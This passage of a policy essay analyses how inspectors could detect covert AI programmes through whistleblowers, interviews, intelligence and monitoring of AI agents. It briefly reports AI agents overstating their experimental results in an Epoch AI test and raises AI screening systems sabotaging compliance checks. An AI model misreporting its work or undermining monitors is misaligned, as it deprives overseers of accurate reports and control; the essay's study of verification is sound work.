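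But admitting everyone would be risky too. Harris and Harris argue that the Chinese government pressures researchers through relatives in China, first by limiting the relatives' careers or medical care and eventually by imprisoning them. They say this can happen to American citizens as well. Some of their evidence is thin. One story, from an unnamed former official, is that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power outage because they could not make a required check-in. The official apparently heard this through a dorm supervisor, and the story doesn't show how many researchers face such pressure.

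A security clearance can't solve this problem, even if investigators have plenty of time. They can find out that a researcher's mother lives in Shanghai, but not what he would do if someone threatened her. Most people with family in China will never face that choice, and investigators have no reliable way to pick out those who will.

Harris and Harris want to admit more foreign researchers through the Limited Access Authorization program, which helps American national laboratories employ foreigners. That seems better than excluding all foreign researchers. A project could also give people access to only part of the work while vetting them, but in a small team they would probably soon guess the rest.

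### Which measures would lower the leak rate?

Prison would probably deter many people from going public, but only if the state could reach them. Snowden went to Russia and has never stood trial in the United States. Israel had to lure Vanunu to Rome before it could imprison him. Long prison sentences therefore work best in a state that also stops people from leaving.

Patriotism may prevent more leaks than prison does, because it works on people who could leave safely. It kept nearly everyone quiet during the Manhattan Project, including many foreign-born scientists who had fled fascism and wanted Germany to lose. A state with a covert AI program would find it harder to appeal to patriotism, since it would be asking people to help break their own country's promise. It could claim that its rivals were cheating too, as the KGB told staff in the Soviet biological weapons program. Researchers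 in an authoritarian state would find this claim harder to check.

| Measure | What it would mostly prevent | Would it drive researchers away? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Hiring people with obvious risks, such as large debts | Yes, if they take many months or exclude foreigners |
| Monitoring at work | Copying files | Somewhat |
| Isolation | Careless talk | Yes, unless it affects only a few people |
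| Travel limits | Defection and meetings abroad | Yes, often before they join |
| Long prison sentences | Public disclosure by people within reach | Somewhat |
| Appeals to patriotism | Leaks of all kinds, if staff believe in the program | No, and they may attract some |

People who leave can undo much of the benefit of state controls. At the leak rate suggested by OpenAI's dismissals, a group of 500 has roughly an even chance of exposure within three years. If a state made each person ten times less likely to leak, that chance would fall to about 7%. But if the strict rules also drove out 100 people a year, and each became as likely to leak as before the controls, it would rise to about 25%. Those who left would account for three quarters of the risk. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how much state controls would reduce leaks.

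An authoritarian state's biggest advantage is that it can let unhappy researchers leave the program but keep them in the country, where it can still watch and punish them. Researchers in a democracy can usually move abroad, and they could go to court to challenge a long ban on travel or on working elsewhere. A democratic state could still prosecute leakers, but it would have to depend more on pay, patriotism and its researchers' trust.

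Despite its advantage, the authoritarian state would have fewer researchers to choose from, because many of the best would leave early or never come. Some of those who stayed might be resentful. But the Soviet experience suggests that resentful insiders may wait years for controls to loosen before they talk, and a covert AI program might need only a year or two.

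## How could inspectors learn from the people who do the work?

Foreign inspectors checking an AI agreement would most want to hear from the researchers a state most wants to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues describe three methods of *personnel-based verification*, which means checking compliance through people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. These methods need no new technology, so countries could start using them at short notice. But whistleblower programs and interviews work well only if the inspected state cooperates, and a state with a secret program will want to cooperate as little as it can.

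### Whistleblower programs

A whistleblower needs a safe way to reach the inspectors. Encrypted email won't protect her if the state has a camera above her desk or has tampered with her laptop. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run a secure office near the company's, and that the state regularly send the relevant employees there. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could tell who had talked.

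The visits could also help someone who has seen a violation without recognizing it. Suppose a state declares that a group of chips ran weather simulations throughout March, but an engineer remembers running a language model on them that month. She would notice the problem if she could read the declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest showing it to her on a closely supervised computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. This would protect the company's secrets from the inspectors and prevent the company from finding out which line she had questioned.

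The number of people who could report a violation depends on the type of violation. If a state lies about what a declared project does, the project's researchers and the officials who ordered the lie would know. If it secretly uses a declared data center, the staff who manage the chips might know too. An undeclared data center involves many more people, including builders, security guards, suppliers, and finance and procurement staff who see the bills.

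All this works only if a state lets its employees meet foreign officials in private and sends the right ones. It might leave some people off its list of employees or send impostors. Inspectors could check the list against research papers and social media, and test whether each person sent knows what someone in that job should know. An impostor could also report the deception. Big suppliers are harder to cover. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have around 100,000 employees each, so inspectors could meet only the most relevant ones.

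Baker and colleagues admit that a state might still succeed if it compartmentalized the work well and chose loyal people, much as the Soviet biological weapons program did.

### Interviews

Inspectors can learn from an interview even when the person interviewed wants to hide something. Five engineers with a shared cover story have to agree on its details, such as who ran the weather model in March and what went wrong with it. Inspectors can question them separately and compare their answers.

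The state has to make its people available for interviews and agree on the questions. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow list of subjects so that inspectors could not use them to seek trade secrets. But a narrow list also shows the state which answers to rehearse. Baker and colleagues concede that the usefulness of interviews depends on how well the people involved can lie.

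The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher cites it as a precedent and suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The convention has representatives of the inspected state sit in. Their presence protects the researcher from bullying by foreign officials, but hardly anyone would confess to a violation in front of the government that ordered it. Supervised interviews are therefore useful mainly for catching inconsistencies, and someone who wants to report a violation would need the private office.

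Governments may also be reluctant to use the rights they have. Under the convention, a member country can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection at any site in another member country, which can't refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.

### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers, recruit insiders as spies and look for payments that suggest someone is renting chips or hiring researchers, all without permission. Scher distinguishes watching known organizations from searching for unknown ones. The search would start with a list of people who could do the banned work.

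Countries with weak intelligence agencies could rely on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to catch the other's violations. International inspectors already depend on such help. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself.

Spying is hostile, other countries can't easily check its results, and nobody knows how well it would work. American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb despite having good sources.

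States can agree to tolerate some spying. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 barred Washington and Moscow from interfering with each other's "national technical means," which are mostly satellites and other remote sensors. Few states would promise not to interfere with foreign agents who approach their scientists.

### Finding a project that nobody has declared

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to find a covert project, followed by the two kinds of intelligence gathering, but expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons work. These judgments are compatible because a small cluster is almost invisible to satellites, while the people who run its experiments can reveal the project before anyone has found the building. The ranking is also only relative, so even the best method could miss most covert projects. Scher remains uncertain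 how easily countries could verify a ban on research.

Scher wants people to have secure ways to report secret projects, including anonymously, and strong incentives to do so. The model is the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

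The SEC can pay whistleblowers because companies pay their fines. A state that broke an AI agreement might never pay one, so the other members would need to set up a fund in advance. The rewards would also have to be large, because AI researchers earn a lot and someone who exposed a secret program might never work in their own country again. A reward of 20% of a $100 million fine would be $20 million, which would probably be enough to make a researcher consider coming forward.

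Large rewards could tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the report. That seems right, but confirming that a hidden program exists could take years, and the whistleblower would carry all the risk in the meantime.

Asylum would reduce that risk, and Scher would extend it to the whistleblower's family, since a state can punish relatives who stay behind. But the family would have to leave the country first, and China already restricts travel by some executives' families. The CIA got Chang Hsien-yi's family out of Taiwan, but he was a senior official and a longtime source. An ordinary engineer could not expect such help, so an anonymous channel would probably be more useful to her.

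An easier measure would be for world leaders to declare publicly that working on a covert AI project is a serious offense, even under orders. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader who was secretly cheating could make this declaration insincerely, but the people running the covert project would then have to explain to new recruits why their own leader had called the work a serious offense.

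A ban would also change who was willing to do the work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The people who continued would presumably be committed to the work and unlikely to report anyone. But a recruiter might have to approach many people who would refuse before finding one who would join, and each person who refused could report the approach.

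### What a small workforce changes

A small workforce makes it practical to interview everyone who matters. The leading AI companies may have only a few thousand technical staff. If an inspector can do four interviews a day for 200 days a year, 13 inspectors could interview 5,000 people twice a year. About 600 inspectors would have needed a year to interview everyone the Manhattan Project had hired by August 1945 once, and many of those people would have had little to tell the inspectors.

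Some specialties are even smaller. A state would probably need hardware security researchers to get around monitoring equipment built into chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. Inspectors might be able to find most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report cheating.

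Inspectors could interview every researcher and still miss a secret program. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 researchers work on one, and each has a 5% chance of giving it away in an interview. There is then about a 92% chance that at least one of them does. If the state coaches them until each has only a 0.5% chance, the overall chance falls to about 22%. Both figures assume that the 50 behave independently, but people who have rehearsed together do not.

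A state can easily vet 50 people, coach them on what to tell inspectors, and watch them closely, which it could not have done for everyone at Hanford. It could also staff the program partly with recent graduates who have published nothing and are not on anyone's list of AI researchers.

Sources are also harder to keep anonymous in a small group. If inspectors demand to see a particular building and only 20 people knew about it, the state has only 20 people to suspect. Inspectors could hide their source by visiting several other sites first, but that gives the state time to clear out the building.

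### Privacy and abuse

A government could use a list of every important AI researcher and their current work to silence some of them, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to find recruits. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk because they collect information only from people who choose to give it.

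Interviews carry more risk, since an inspector could use them to extract trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. The whistleblower could describe the violation and say where to look for evidence, but could not share copies of models, data or code. They would also let the state ask its employees whether inspectors had pressed them for anything else. This safeguard worries me more for researchers in an authoritarian state than for companies, because an official there could use the same conversation to find out who had talked.

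Lie detection is the most troubling of these tools. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Scher puts them near the bottom of the list but is more willing to try them, arguing that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

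Suppose 50 of 5,000 researchers worked in a secret program and lied about it. A test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag 40 of those 50, along with 495 honest researchers. That would narrow the search from 5,000 people to 535, but more than 90% of those flagged would be innocent.

Scher also lists sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. These could make real recruitment harder, because any offer might be a trap. They might also make researchers afraid to report a real offer or to discuss an unusual job with a stranger.

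### What protects AI whistleblowers now

Existing laws protect some people who report AI companies, mainly when the company has broken a law or created a serious danger.

The European Union has the clearest route for insiders to report to inspectors. People who report breaches of its AI Act have had legal protection against retaliation since August 2, 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing the act the same day. Insiders can write to the office anonymously in any EU language and answer its questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secret training run could be over before they hear back, since eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional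 cases.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Its whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers a warning about danger only if the warning concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments also reduced the number of people it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not cover an electrician or an ordinary engineer.

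The United States had no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers as of August 2026. Private employees are protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most dangerous AI work is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Their version would also cover contractors, which could matter a lot for a program that relies on outside builders and technicians.

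Even a good law can be hard to use, because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI stands by its account. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living and takes the researchers' side, so his account may be incomplete. Still, the dispute shows why an agreement would have to specify which conversations with inspectors it protects.

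### Exposing a secret state program

Domestic law would probably not protect somewho exposed a government's secret AI program. The government could classify the program, and secrecy laws generally override whistleblower laws. The European Union's whistleblower directive does not affect national rules on classified information or each member state's power to protect its essential security interests. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a secret military project might not break that law.

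American law has a similar gap. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but not if they publicly reveal classified information. Employees of intelligence agencies can take a classified complaint to an inspector general or Congress, but both are part of the government running the program, and neither has to tell the other parties to an agreement about the complaint.

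A researcher who went directly to foreign inspectors might face espionage charges. An agreement could require its members to make such reports legal. This protection would help if a company or a rogue agency was cheating, because the rest of the government might honor it. If the country's leaders had ordered the violation, they could ignore the protection or charge the researcher with something else. Russia put the chemist Vil Mirzayanov on trial a year after it had signed the treaty banning chemical weapons.

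Foreign governments can offer a researcher money and asylum, but they can't protect her while she is still inside the country being inspected. US regulators already accept ordinary tips from abroad despite having little power to shield the people who send them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The researcher's safety would depend on the inspectors keeping her name secret, or on her leaving before they acted on her information.

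## What happens if AI systems do most of the research?

If AI systems did most of the research, a covert program might need to inform only a few dozen people instead of hundreds, and inspectors would have far fewer people to learn from. AI companies have not reached that point. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, already do much of the work at Anthropic, but the company has kept hiring, and models are still bad at inventing new methods.

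### Who would still need to know

Most people on a model's contributor list write code, prepare data, run experiments or check results. If agents took over all of that, the program would still need leaders, data center staff and overseers.

AI systems would probably replace the leaders last, because somebody has to make the political decision to break an agreement, find the money and decide what to do with the finished model. Data center staff would also be needed for as long as chips fail and cooling systems leak. But they would not need to know what the chips were computing, so a state could keep the project secret from most of them.

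Overseers choose which problems the agents work on and check the results. The number of overseers a program needs depends on how much its leaders trust the agents. Leaders who trust the agents too much may waste months of computing on a false result or lose control of the system they are building. But having people check everything will require many more researchers, all of whom will know the secret.

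At the leak rate that OpenAI's dismissals suggest, a program with 20 informed people would have about a 3% chance of exposure within three years, compared with roughly an even chance for one with 500. The smaller program would be less likely to be exposed unless its members were each about 25 times as likely to talk.

This advantage goes mainly to programs that start small. If a state began with 500 researchers and then automated the work of 480 of them, those 480 people would still remember what they had worked on, and some might resent losing their jobs.

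Each remaining insider could also reveal more. Agents can only use information they can read, so people who rely on them have to write things down. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing work done in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace." In a program that keeps such written records, an overseer who wanted to steal the research could ask an agent to find and summarize it. The state could limit what each agent reads, but that would make the agents less useful.

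### What Anthropic found about its own workforce

The most detailed evidence from inside an AI company comes from the study that reported the six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours at Anthropic in August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, AI-use logs, output measures, surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews.

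In Anthropic's research organization, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, ran for 19 hours for every hour employees worked, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The full ratio must be higher, because this one leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. At 19 to 1, 20 people working for an hour would get 380 hours of agent work, more than DeepSeek-V4's 318 contributors could supply in that hour. But the ratio measures how long agents ran rather than how much they achieved, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's.

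Anthropic's staff tripled in a year, and its technical staff grew too, but the share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 companies that use its models, also found few layoffs but reduced hiring at those companies.

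If a covert program automated in the same order, it would first replace the people who had the least to leak. The senior researchers who stayed would be the ones who could explain the whole model to a rival, so halving the staff might reduce the risk of the program's methods leaking by much less than half.

Agents may be able to replace researchers even though Anthropic is growing, because a company in a race will use extra capacity to do more, whereas a covert program could use it to stay small. Engineers at Anthropic were each making about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. They acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random, so some of the rise may reflect which engineers chose to start early. Anthropic's results also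 call for some caution because the company sells these agents.

The people who oversee AI agents look hard to replace so far. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. The share of those sessions that employees used to manage agents, for example by writing their instructions or monitoring their work, rose from 10% in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

### Can models do the researchers' part?

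Two October 2026 tests of AI research ability seem to conflict. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Epoch AI found that models could not match a training method people had recently invented.

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure judgment separately from coding skill. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert described an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. They could keep proposing experiments until they had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

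Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. It typically needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what an expert achieved in 40. Because there were only eight tasks, the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

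*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. They also overstated their results, which is the kind of failure that overseers have to catch.

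The two findings are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a reliable score, and the models did well by tuning and combining known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a newly invented component. But the human experts did not invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Epoch AI compared the agents with one published success, although most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too.

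Models also seem weaker at deciding what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

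A state that only wants to catch up could therefore benefit from automation sooner than one that wants to lead. Catching up mostly means combining methods that others have already found, which models do well. Choosing experiments better would also shorten the time the state had to keep its secret. If the 2.3-fold advantage held at a larger scale, experiments that would take human experts a year would take models about five months on the same chips.

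### When a covert project needs only computing power

According to Scher, a covert AI project today needs both computing power and human experts, whom other governments can watch, question or recruit. Once AI systems can do the research, Scher argues, a state can copy them instead of hiring people, and computing power becomes the only scarce input. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for an agreement, especially if such systems exist before the agreement takes effect.

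Human sources would lose much of their value. If each secret researcher has a 5% chance of revealing the program in an interview, cutting their number from 50 to five lowers the inspectors' chance of discovering it from 92% to 23%. A foreign intelligence agency would also struggle to notice that five people had stopped publishing. Scher's high ranking of whistleblowers makes sense if people still do the research.

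The argument holds only if the project has a capable model and enough chips. Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research. If it is the main limit, a state with 1,000 hidden chips would gain little from adding thousands of AI systems as researchers, because it would have too few chips to run their experiments.

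Agents also need chips to run on. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At most $100 of that paid for the chip that ran the experiments, so the agents cost at least $182. If both prices reflect chip time, replacing people with agents would roughly triple the number of chips a very small project needs. The proportional increase would be smaller for a big project, since an experiment on 1,000 chips doesn't take 1,000 times as much planning. Automation would therefore make a covert project's hardware slightly easier to detect, but the project would be much harder to find through its researchers.

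### The people who run the machines

Even if AI systems did most of the research, people would still have to build and run the data center. Inspectors could shift their attention from researchers to technicians, electricians and suppliers. A reward fund would also be more effective, since a sum that a rich researcher might ignore could change a technician's life.

This reply assumes that such people can recognize a violation, which is harder if the state is secretly misusing a declared site. It is therefore strongest for large hidden sites and weakest for a project that uses part of an existing site.

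It also assumes that some of them are willing to talk. Baker and colleagues describe alternatives that don't rely on staff, such as security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and power meters. But they expect a state could probably get around these until researchers solve several technical problems. Inspectors would also have to find the chips before anyone could attach such devices to them.

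### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI agents replace human researchers, fewer people will be able to blow the whistle on banned research. An agreement could require developers to train models to refuse such research and to report anyone who asks for it.

Some models already refuse some AI research. The Anthropic models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, but other models did it. A state whose model refused would probably switch to another model or retrain the one it had.

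Reporting would be even easier to prevent. A model can't contact inspectors from a data center with no outside connection. A state can also compartmentalize AI agents far more thoroughly than people. Biopreparat's scientists learned things from friends over the years, but a state can give one copy of a model a single task, tell it that the work is legal, and then delete the record. AI reporting would expose a covert project only if the state left the reporting behavior intact, gave the model a way to contact inspectors, and showed it enough of the work to recognize the violation, and a state that had decided to cheat would have no reason to do any of these things.

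The idea is more promising for companies that have declared their work. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all of these companies' code, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations to inspectors, such as a new training algorithm, so the companies could keep their other secrets. The proposal assumes that inspectors can confirm that the screening happens every time, and that the system is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the checks.

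### Fewer legal objections to monitoring

Scher also points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. A government that read everything a researcher wrote for a year would violate her privacy, and in many countries a court might stop it. Reading everything an agent wrote would be much less intrusive, although its records could still contain trade secrets and its users' private messages. If agents did most of the research, inspectors could therefore learn much more about it than they could from interviews.

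Monitoring the agents would make it harder for a declared company to cheat, but it would miss research in any data center that inspectors had not found. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, Scher thinks monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster in the world. The state could also disguise banned research as permitted work.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by preventing anyone from building models that can automate the research. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on tests of AI research ability. The limits would have to take effect before such models existed, and inspectors would need tests that could show what a model can't do, which current tests can't do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty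 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.
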